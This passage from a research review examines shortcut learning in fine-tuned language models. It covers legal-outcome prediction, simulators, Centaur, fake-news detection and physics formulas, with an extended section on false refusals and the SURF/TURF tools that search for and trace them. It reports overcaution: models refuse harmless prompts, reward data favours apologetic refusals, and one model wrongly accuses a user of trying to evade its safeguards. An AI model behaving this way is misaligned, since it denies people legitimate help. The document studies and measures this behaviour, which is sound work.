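The most common outcome can be a win for the applicant rather than a rejection. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 89.8% of 1,000 test cases, so always predicting a violation would be right almost 90% of the time. The study tested language models on 100 cases with a violation and 100 of the roughly 102 without, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

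The choice of measure can also change which of two models looks better. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) predicts decisions of British employment tribunals from 13,937 cases. Its basic fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 43.2 but a weighted F1 of 60.9. Weighted F1 counts each outcome in proportion to its frequency, so the gap means that the model did worse on the rarer outcomes. Among the more elaborate versions, one had a macro-F1 of 50.7 and a weighted F1 of 64.6, and another had 52.7 and 64.5. The second is better by macro-F1 and very slightly worse by weighted F1.

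Poor results on rare outcomes do not prove that fine-tuning taught a model to favour the common ones. In *RTI-Bench* (2026), Mistral 7B classified decisions on Indian requests for government information without being fine-tuned on them. It was right in 57.3% of cases, but its macro-F1, which gives rare and common outcomes equal weight, was 37.0%.

| Outcome | Cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
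| Information ordered | 39 | 71.8% | 73.7% |
| Appeal dismissed | 37 | 64.9% | 85.7% |
| Partial relief | 10 | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Penalty imposed | 9 | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| Sent back | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mistral found only one of the 10 cases of partial relief, but its precision of 5.9% means that it predicted this outcome 17 times. The model evidently confused partial relief with other outcomes rather than always giving the most common answer, which recall alone would not have shown.

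The Swiss runs show that accuracy and recall on the rarer outcome can move in opposite directions after fine-tuning. But none of these court studies shows the full pattern of the office example, in which a fine-tuned model writes stock rejections, scores well and rejects the unusual cases that deserved acceptance. The Swiss models output labels, so the wording of rejections played no part, and the figures do not show whether the missed approvals were unusual.

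Wehnert and colleagues looked for words associated with dismissal, using a list of terms for people that experts advise against using. The associations were mostly weak. For example, 79.7% of the occurrences of "victime", French for "victim", were in dismissed cases, compared with 76.2% of all training cases. A cue that weak would lower the training loss far less than the unusual records do in the office example.

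### Simulators and their error messages

The problem can be more extreme for models that simulate software, because most of the commands in a log may have failed. On the ALFWorld steps where Che and colleagues' model phrased its own commands, a simulator that always predicted no change would be right at least 98% of the time.

A benchmark can limit this by fixing the mix of outcomes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the recorded state of a program, a command and the code that executes it. Each model had to predict the program's reply and any changes to its state. Of the 400 items, 20 were commands that failed, 80 were commands that succeeded without changing anything, and 300 changed the state. A model that always predicted no change would therefore get the state right in only 25% of items.

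All seven models predicted the state correctly in 97–100% of items where nothing changed, but they did much worse when something did. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 22% of items right when one or two things changed, 8.5% when three to six did and 4% when seven or more did. Overall, it got 10% of the 300 items with changes right and 32.5% of the whole benchmark. On a test where nothing changed in 90% of items, the same model would score about 91%, and a program that never predicts a change would score 90%.

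These results don't show that the models were biased towards predicting failure, because a model can get a change wrong by predicting the wrong new value as well as by predicting no change. Liu and colleagues also used the models as supplied, without fine-tuning them on error messages.

Their results also include an automatic score that was misleadingly low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the program's reply for only 15% of the failed commands, though it correctly left the state unchanged every time. It returned the error message without the structured wrapper the program puts around it. The reply score required an exact match, so these correctly predicted failures counted as mistakes.

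*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether models expect too many failures. The study gave 20 models a record of earlier commands and responses, then asked for the response to one more command. In 155 of the 1,632 tasks, the program returned an error or blocked the command.

Pooled over all models, success was 53.2% on those tasks and 16.2% on the rest. The models predicted an error in only 1.21% of answers where the command succeeded, so a general tendency to predict errors is unlikely to explain the gap. They made the opposite mistake more often, predicting success in 6.58% of the cases where the program returned an error.

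The error tasks seem to have been easier for other reasons. Almost all of them left the state unchanged, and their correct responses had a median length of 464 characters, compared with 1,994 for the other tasks. When Saban and colleagues compared error tasks with normal tasks from the same generator, the gap shrank from 37 to 4.6 points.

The 1.21% may be too low. In about 17% of the failures on normal tasks, the answer did not show whether the model was predicting success or an error. A normal response can also contain rejections, for example when a program processes a batch of requests and denies some. The count of predicted errors leaves these rejections out, and Saban and colleagues estimate that 29% of the correct normal responses contain them.

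In one group of 76 tasks, 17 of the 20 models denied at least one request for a reason that the program's actual results did not support. Saban and colleagues traced one such denial by Grok 4.6 step by step. The program kept a number for each resource and changed it many times without displaying it. Grok arrived at 262 instead of 89. It then applied the rules correctly to 262, concluded that the resource was suspended, and denied a request that the program had allowed. This false rejection came from an error in tracking the number, not from a rule that favours rejection.

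*GLOBEBENCH* provides little evidence about how fine-tuning on skewed outcomes affects models. Saban and colleagues used eighteen general-purpose models without further training. Developers trained the other two models, Qwen-AgentWorld and the Digital World Model, for simulation, but the mix of outcomes in that training is unknown. These two succeeded on 30% and 10% of the error tasks, less than most of the general-purpose models. These low scores don't suggest that the two models predict errors too readily, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because a predicted error with the wrong details also counts as a failure.

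### When the grader prefers a refusal

The choice of how to score refusals can change a result considerably. Four Claude models in *GLOBEBENCH* declined many tasks, mostly because of Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks, which can also block harmless work. Saban and colleagues counted these refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 of the 1,632 tasks and passed 430, a success rate of 26%. Among the tasks it did not refuse, the rate was 45%.

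In safety tests, the scorer is more likely to favour a refusal. The scorer is often a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to reflect human preferences. Developers can use these scores to rank finished assistants or as the reward in training. To check a reward model, they can give it pairs of answers and count how often it scores the preferred answer higher.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark of this kind. GPT-4o read batches of examples without being told which answers people preferred. It proposed patterns, such as whether a text contains "sorry", and wrote a line of code for each that returns true or false for a given text. Qwen3-32B checked whether each line of code matched the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrote any that did not.

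Ravuru and Srivastava then ran the code on all the examples. In one part of the data, they tested whether each pattern was associated with the preferred answer or the other one, correcting for the large number of patterns tested. They kept an association only if it also held in a separate part of the data. In the safety examples, 61 patterns passed. The table shows some of them.

| Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio | Precision |
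|---|---|---|---|
| Request about personal information, refusal phrase in the answer | Preferred answer | 161 | 1.00 |
| Apologetic word such as "sorry" | Preferred answer | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Opens with an apology or refusal phrase | Preferred answer | 15.6 | 0.78 |
| Word such as "cannot" or "unable" | Preferred answer | 10.2 | 0.67 |
| Contains digits | Other answer | 2.4 | 0.82 |

People preferred 78% of the answers that opened with an apology or refusal phrase, which is odds of about 3.5 to 1. Dividing by the odds ratio of 15.6 gives odds of about 0.23 to 1 for the remaining answers, so people preferred about 19% of those.

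The odds ratio of 161 needs more caution. The main text of *UNMASK* gives it for apologetic refusals, but the full list gives it for refusals of requests about personal information. The precision of 1.00 also means that the validation data contained no or almost no counterexamples. Without counterexamples, an odds ratio is infinite unless one adjusts the calculation, so its exact value means little.

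Suppose a reward model learned to give a high score to any answer that opens with an apology. It would pick the preferred answer in many safety comparisons, and its developers might conclude that it judges safety well. If they used it to train an assistant, the assistant would also earn high rewards for responding to harmless requests with an apology. Its automatic score would rise along with its false refusals.

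Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so their results show only that the data would allow such a shortcut. In their experiments with text classifiers, they edited texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the predictions changed.

A high odds ratio between a pattern and a label doesn't establish that a model uses the pattern. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers tested, though few edited examples were available for that test. Words shared by the two sentences had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of only 3.5. Removing this pattern lowered the predicted probability of the associated label by 15 percentage points on average.

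The association between words of refusal and high scores may also be reasonable. If most requests in the safety examples are harmful, refusing is usually the right answer, and refusals usually contain such words. Telling a sound preference from a shortcut requires testing the reward model on harmless requests for which people preferred a helpful answer. If it still scores an apologetic refusal above the helpful answer, it has learned to favour refusals as such.

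### Models that accept too much

Some models have the opposite fault and accept questions they should reject. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Half of the problems were solvable. In the other half, the stated load would make the beam collapse or the stated speed would burst the disk, so some of the requested values do not exist and the model should answer "cannot solve".

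The table shows six of the models. A false alarm is a solvable problem that the model rejected, in other words a false rejection.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | False alarms | Solvable problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 30 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
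| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 36 of 38 |

A test needs both solvable and impossible problems to distinguish good judgement from a default to one answer. If the beam test had contained only impossible problems, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol would have tied at 19 out of 20, although Luna also rejected almost half of the solvable ones. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would have tied if the test had contained only solvable problems. A defended model's high score for rejecting attacks has the same limitation, since a model that rejects every prompt would score 100%.

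Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted the impossible beams even though they could calculate the limit. When Yang and Wang asked for the limit alone, each model's median error was at most 0.014%, while some of the accepted loads exceeded the limit by 10% to 30%. In a later test with new designs, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design and raised no false alarms when asked only whether the load or speed was feasible. They had accepted some of the same designs when asked for a full solution.

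The wording of the beam problems could explain part of the result. Most of the impossible beams become possible if the middle support is as strong as the stronger of the two sections that meet there, which the original text didn't rule out. But six beams are impossible on either reading, and Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected only one of them. When Yang and Wang stated the intended rule, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20.

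An automatic score can also conflict with the text of the answer. The three models accepted 74 impossible problems in the main test. In 27 of those replies, the explanation included either a statement that the load or speed exceeded the limit or a limit lower than the load or speed, but the status was still "solved". Software that reads only the status would treat these replies as valid solutions, while a grader that reads the explanation might count them as rejections.

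Yang and Wang found that current models do not generally favour rejection, and that one model can reject too often while another accepts too often. But they tested the models as their providers supply them, so their results do not show what a model would do after fine-tuning on records in which most designs fail.

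## Comparison with other cases of shortcut learning

Shortcut learning was observed before machine learning existed. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to small movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight.

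One can describe any case of shortcut learning by its cue, why the cue was available, the score it raised and the test that exposed it. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, used the questioner's posture as his cue. This cue was available because people normally know the answers to the sums they set, and it raised the number of correct answers he gave. Tests in which the questioner didn't know the answer exposed the shortcut.

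Researchers found similar problems in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual data sets, paid workers wrote the second sentence, and they often produced a contradiction by using a word such as "nobody" or "never". Gururangan et al. (2018) and Poliak et al. (2018) showed that models could do much better than chance without seeing the first sentence. McCoy et al. (2019) found that models tended to judge that the second sentence followed from the first if it reused the same words. Such a model might conclude that the judge saw the lawyer from "The judge was seen by the lawyer".

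The 2018 studies removed information that the task requires and checked how much of the score remained. Critics later used the same method on Centaur, a much larger model.

### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned it from Llama 3.1 70B and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, July 2025). Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Each training text describes one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The training loss counted only the tokens for the person's choices.

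Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Their score was the average negative log-likelihood of each choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58, and specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

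The Nature paper presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), an earlier version of the paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition.

The possible shortcut is to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. Suppose someone choosing between two slot machines stays with the same one 90% of the time. A rule that uses only this habit and the last choice has a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for giving each machine a 50% chance, without using any information about what the machines pay. Testing on new participants doesn't reveal this shortcut, because they tend to repeat their choices too.

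Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies of this kind. When they removed the task description, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models. On other tasks, it did poorly when they removed the choice history.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best:

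- They removed the instructions but kept the account of what the person saw and did. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks and Llama on two.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". The counts were the same.
- They removed everything except the choices. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

Liu and Ding infer that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions. The first two tests are weak evidence for this. In one task, people decided which trees to plant in a garden. Without the instructions, the text still gave each tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key pressed and the points earned, so a careful reader could work out the task. The people in the records had never seen the order to answer "J", so a good predictor of their choices should ignore it.

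The choices-only test is more convincing, but it succeeded on only two of the four tasks, the ones that suited Centaur best. Every alteration also made Centaur's predictions significantly worse (p = 0.006 in one comparison and below 0.001 in the rest), so Centaur was using some of the missing information.

### How much depends on the task

The main evidence against the shortcut account comes from smaller models of the same kind. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen models on Psych-101. They then removed parts of the prompt for eight of them in 27 experiments, far more than the four that each earlier critique had covered. For an experiment with k possible responses, they calculated

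R = (ln k − loss with the altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

Guessing evenly gives a loss of ln k, so R is 1 if the model's loss is zero, 0 if the model does as well as guessing, and negative if it does worse.

| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced by vague words such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Choice history and a list of allowed responses only | −0.26 |

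Removing the instructions barely reduced accuracy, as Liu and Ding had found. Removing what people saw and what happened after each choice made the predictions fail, even though the choices and the layout of the text remained. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither choice history nor layout is enough for accurate prediction. However, choice history did preserve much of the accuracy on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, so the models' reliance on it seems to vary by task.

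The negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing. A model that made good use of the choice history would do about as well as guessing at worst, which suggests that the unfamiliar prompts misled these models. The experiment therefore shows that these models need the missing content, but it does not show how well a model could predict from choices alone.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) addressed that question with simulated participants, whose decision rule is known exactly. In one condition, the participants chose among four slot machines using only the rewards they had received, apart from some random choices. A Llama model fine-tuned on their choices and rewards predicted their choices with a loss of 0.392. Another, fine-tuned without the rewards, reached 0.475, compared with 1.386 for guessing evenly among the machines. Earlier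 choices carry information about earlier rewards because participants tend to return to a machine that pays. Good predictions without the rewards therefore don't show that participants ignored them.

Xie then kept each participant's choices but swapped in another participant's rewards. This raised the true decision rule's loss by 2.07 but the fine-tuned Llama's by only 0.19, so Llama evidently depended on rewards much less than the participants did. In a second task, where participants searched a grid, the loss rose by 1.50 for the true rule and 0.72 for Llama. These models weren't Centaur, and Xie fine-tuned Llama only once per condition, but the result shows that a language model can predict choices well while underusing what caused them.

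### When Centaur makes the choices

Another test lets the model continue from its own choices instead of a person's. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and swapped the odds after 50 trials. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts a sensible player's choices well except around the swap. When the rule plays by itself, it tends to stay with the same machine and doesn't respond to the change.

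Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but it adapted less after the swap when it played by itself, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people, so this part of the study can't show directly how human its behaviour was. A second task used human data. People explore more with six free choices ahead of them than with one, but Centaur's own play did not show this effect.

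Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for Centaur on the same task. When it played by itself, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. The two research groups summarised behaviour differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, since averages can match even when choices change differently over a session.

The Nature paper also has evidence that is hard to explain by choice history alone. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama in a familiar experiment with a new cover story (a loss of 0.51 against 0.63), in one with three options instead of two (0.42 against 0.62), and in a logical reasoning test of a kind absent from Psych-101 (1.65 against 1.92). But Oh and Gobet found that their smaller models transferred less well to new experiments than to new participants. All fourteen beat the best model without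 fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B, on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three beat it on 18 new experiments.

The evidence suggests that models like Centaur use both the task and the choice history, in proportions that vary between experiments. The history is legitimate evidence for predicting someone's next key press. It becomes a shortcut when a researcher uses the model to simulate people who have made no choices yet, or to explain why people choose as they do. Whether or not a model relies on the history, a close fit doesn't establish why people choose as they do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) obtained a fit comparable to Centaur's on one well-known task from language models that had only looked up a description of how the task works.

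### Sentence patterns as a sign of the topic

Centaur's cue carries real information about the answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies a cue that need not carry any. This cue is the grammatical pattern of a question, defined as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In the paper's opening example, a model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

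To see how this could arise, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern belonging to another kind of fact. Accuracy fell only to 93% when they kept the usual pattern but swapped key words for their opposites.

These figures show that a model can learn the link between pattern and topic, but they make this seem more unreasonable than it is. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences, which state only that one thing is somehow associated with another, so a model had little besides the pattern to indicate whether the answer should be, say, a country or a genre. The nonsense question is also an extreme case. In this experiment, nonsense in the usual pattern led to the right answer only 13–24% of the time.

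Results for ordinary training data are mixed. Instruction collections often reuse a few templates for many examples of a task, and Shaib and colleagues tested released models on tasks from one such collection. When OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy was 85% on prompts that kept the usual pattern but used synonyms, and 48% on prompts with a pattern from elsewhere. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both cases. The false denials in Tülu 3 may have a similar cause, since the training questions about inventions shared one form.

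### A fake-news test that measured the publisher

A popular dataset for training fake-news detectors contains 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles, and models routinely score about 99% on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, traced these scores to how the articles were collected. The real articles all come from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a model can separate them by publisher without assessing whether they are true.

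Some cues were easy to find. Real and fake articles have no subject labels in common, so a classifier given only the label was right every time. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. Verma removed the labels, the name and thousands of duplicates, but the F1 score for fake articles fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it to 0.926. The remaining cue was house style, which is spread over too many words to delete.

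Verma then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on some subjects and tested it on others. Its F1 fell from 0.999 on a random split to 0.259 on the unseen subjects. It detected almost every fake article, but only 15% of the articles it labelled fake were fake. These figures imply that it labelled about 77% of the real articles fake, which closely resembles false rejection. About 60% of its training articles were fake, so it may have been defaulting to the more common label when an article looked unfamiliar, though topic or style could have had the same effect.

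Ordinary checks did not reveal the shortcut. The same model had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects. It still scored 0.992 on articles published later, because the publishers' style had not changed. The F1 of a simpler word-counting model fell less on the new subjects, to 0.807, and much of that fall came from the smaller share of fake articles there.

All three of Verma's models were less accurate than a baseline that labels every claim true when tested on LIAR, a separate collection of political claims rated by fact-checkers. This is a harsh test, since the claims average 18 words, while the training articles average about 415. Even so, the models had learned almost nothing that helped them tell true claims from false ones.

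### Physics formulas used outside their range

A shortcut can also be a method that is normally correct. When the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises slightly, its extra heating effect is roughly proportional to the increase. For a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 72 cases in which a standard formula stops working in this way. It uses matched problems that differ in one condition, so that the formula holds in one and fails in the other.

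Sixteen set-ups of openly available models were 13–57 percentage points less accurate when the standard formula didn't apply than when it did. Between 32% and 69% of their wrong answers were within 2% of the value the standard formula gives. Lack of knowledge explains part of the drop in accuracy. Warning the models that the formula didn't apply raised accuracy by at most 8.4 points, whereas giving them the right formula closed most of the gap.

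DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes gave the standard formula's value even after judging the formula invalid. Among the problems it got wrong, its answer equalled that value in 53% of cases where it had judged the formula invalid, compared with 52% where it had judged the formula valid.

Ran and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct final answers. On 46 new problems where the usual method fails, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 16.8%. But on the training problems, the share of remaining wrong answers that matched the standard formula's value rose from 29.8% to 74.5%.

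The share of errors that come from wrongly using the standard formula can rise even if the model doesn't make that mistake more often. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems wrong before training, 24 of them by using the standard formula. Afterwards it gets 30 wrong, 22 of them that way. The share rises from 30% to 73%, although the number falls from 24 to 22. Ran and colleagues note that the errors before and after training come from different sets of cases.

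Other results suggest that the reward did not teach Qwen3-8B when a formula applies. On the cases it had learned to solve, the model became 9.5 points worse at telling whether the standard formula was valid. When it instead learned from a copy of itself that had the right formula in its prompt, only 16.1% of the remaining errors matched the standard value. Leading models that reasoned before answering solved 97–99% of the 46 new problems, so not all language models have this weakness.

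### The cases side by side

The last row of the table describes refusals in safety training, the best-studied kind of templated rejection.

| Case | Cue | Why the cue was available | Score it raised | Test that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans | Questioner's movements | Questioners knew the answers | Correct answers | A questioner who didn't know |
| Language inference | Negation words, shared words | Writers' habits | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Hiding the first sentence; same words with a new meaning |
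| Centaur | A person's earlier choices | People repeat themselves | Fit to the next choice | Removing the task; letting the model play by itself |
| Sentence patterns | Order of parts of speech | Each topic had its own pattern | Accuracy within a topic | A pattern from another topic |
| Fake news | Publisher's style | Real and fake articles had different publishers | F1 on a random split | New subjects; another collection |
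| Physics formulas | Familiar type of problem | The standard formula usually works | Accuracy of final answers | Changing one condition |
| Templated refusals | Harmful-sounding words, and the refusal's own opening | Few harmless look-alikes; stock answers | Share of harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |

### What is particular to templated rejection

Templated rejection combines three features that the other cases only partly share. One is that part of the cue is in the target text. The opening words of a written rejection influence the rest of the answer, as Kim and Kim found when they moved the refusal statement. The label that a fake-news classifier gives an article has no such further effect.

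Centaur is the closest parallel, because each choice it makes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Once it settles on one slot machine, it can keep choosing that machine, much as an answer that opens with an apology goes on to refuse. Liu and Ding mention another partial parallel from multiple-choice reading tests, where "all of the above" is often the right answer and fine-tuned models learn to prefer it even when it is wrong. The cue is again the wording of an answer, but the model picks that answer from a list instead of continuing it.

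A wrong rejection can also be mistaken for caution. Anyone with the right formula can see that 5.35 should have been 3.71, but a refusal contains no figure to check, and the person who receives it may not know that a useful answer was possible. Similarly, rejected applicants may not know that their applications could have succeeded if they never learn how similar cases ended.

Finally, the dominant outcome is often correct. In the fake-news collection, 46% of the articles were fake after Verma removed duplicates, so always giving the same answer would be right little more than half the time. A model that scored 99% had to be using some cue, though it was unclear which one. Among the office's unusual applications, a model that rejects every one is right 98% of the time, as often as a model that judges them very well. Someone who checked 20 of those rejections at random would have about a two-in-three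 chance of finding no mistakes.

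## Finding a rejection rule and weakening it

Because a random check can easily miss the mistakes of a rule that is usually right, it helps to search where mistakes are likely.

### Searching for false rejections

Murray and colleagues built such a search, called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It only sends prompts to a model and reads the answers, so it works on commercial models too. The user writes a rubric that describes a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and when that behaviour is out of place. The search also needs a stock of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract these from the Tülu 3 training prompts. The search then repeats five steps:

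1. Draw up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have a judge model score each answer against the rubric from 0 to 100, where a score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
5. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that used it, and draw the next round's attributes in proportion to these weights.

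Suppose the search has kept two prompts about invoices, with scores of 90 and 80, and one prompt in Dutch with a score of 40. The invoice attribute gets a weight of 170 and the Dutch one 40, so the next round uses invoices about four times as often. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, and the scores levelled off after 5 to 15 rounds.

One of their rubrics scored answers for wrongly contradicting the user. When asked "Remember Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law?", a model replied that the question was a fabricated attempt to get past its safeguards, and this reply scored 91. Another answer, which doubted a user's account of a PhD because the colleagues' names sounded generic, scored 73.

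The table shows how many of the 75 final outputs for each model broke the rubric.

| Model | False refusals | Wrong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% |

These figures cover only the 75 prompts selected by a targeted search, so they don't measure how often the models wrongly refuse in normal use. With the usual settings, the search tries 27,000 to 81,000 prompts and steers towards failures. A model could therefore reach 100% by wrongly refusing just 0.1% to 0.3% of the prompts tried. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on fixed sets of prompts. Counting only unanimous refusals, the models refused 0.4–2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2–45.2%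 of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals.

The 1% for Opus 4.5 may be too low because Murray and colleagues also used Opus 4.5 as a judge, and a model may be lenient when scoring refusals that resemble its own.

The failures that SURF finds are mostly repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. Except in the search for misplaced mathematics, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. When the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the searches found far fewer failures, and those recurred less often. A developer should therefore search with the system prompt that users will have.

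### Tracing a rejection to the training data

Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), searches for the training examples that could have taught the model a faulty answer. It needs the training data, so they used it on Tülu 3, whose data is public.

To prepare, a language model describes every training prompt and every training answer with ten attributes each. For Tülu 3, that makes about 9.4 million prompt attributes. A clustering program sorts these into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. TURF then works backwards from the faulty answer:

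1. One judge model lists ten attributes of the answer without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which has the rubric, picks the three most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of the three, the program finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those answers and counts how often each group of prompt features occurs.
4. Among the features of the prompt that caused the failure, it reports the one with the highest count as the suspected trigger.

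The first judge works without the rubric because a judge that had it tended to repeat it, with attributes such as "didn't follow instructions".

Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code. TURF traced this to formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding collection. Tülu 3 also sometimes claims that its developer made other companies' models. The count for this was only 212, but only 220 training prompts teach the model who made it. A narrow trigger can therefore cause a behavior despite having a low count. The 250 or so false-invention questions would probably have a low count for the same reason.

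A high count can also mislead, because a feature that is common throughout the data will occur often among any 1,000 prompts. It helps to compare the count with the feature's share of the whole data set. Murray and colleagues' counts concern unwanted code and model identity, so they don't show how well TURF traces rejections. A keyword search was enough for the refusals about the iPhone 13.

### A test sequence

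A developer who suspects that a fine-tuned model rejects too much should first check that the model is responsible. Some providers run a separate classifier that blocks prompts before the model answers. On a set of difficult but harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that such a classifier blocked 17.4%, while the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the rejections therefore came from the classifier.

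A person or a capable judge model also has to read the answers. Across all the prompts in the same study, a search for stock refusal openings gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from a judge, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%, because the model phrased its refusals conversationally.

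Four tests then narrow down the cause.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy with the majority baseline | Whether the model does better than a constant answer | Which part of the input it uses |
| Split the results by outcome and suspected cue | Which kind of case fails | Whether the cue causes the failures or those cases are just harder |
| Change only the cue in matched pairs, with control edits | Whether the cue changes the outcome | Where the model learned this |
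| Retrain without the suspected examples | Whether those examples contribute | Which of their features matters, and how the model represents it |

In the office example, the first two tests point to the unusual applications. The developer could then create matched pairs by submitting the same application on both the current form and the outdated one. Suppose the outcome differs in six pairs, and in all six the outdated form is the one rejected. If the form had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would go the same way about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶).

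*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used GPT-4o-mini to help write such pairs by replacing the sensitive part of each prompt with something harmless. The model had to keep the opening and the key words, and at least half of the distinct words across the two prompts had to appear in both. "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" would pass, since they share six of eight distinct words. The automatic checks left 269 sets of prompts.

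Control edits, such as the random technical terms that Li, Yu and colleagues inserted, help separate wording from meaning, and so do paraphrases. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) put a statement of legal authority, such as being a lawyer, in front of 200 requests and then reworded the statement. Llama refused 11 requests with one version of the lawyer statement and 12 with the other, both far above the rate without any statement, so the claim mattered more than its wording. For Apertus, another model, rewording the lawyer statement raised refusals from 34 to 57, so wording mattered too.

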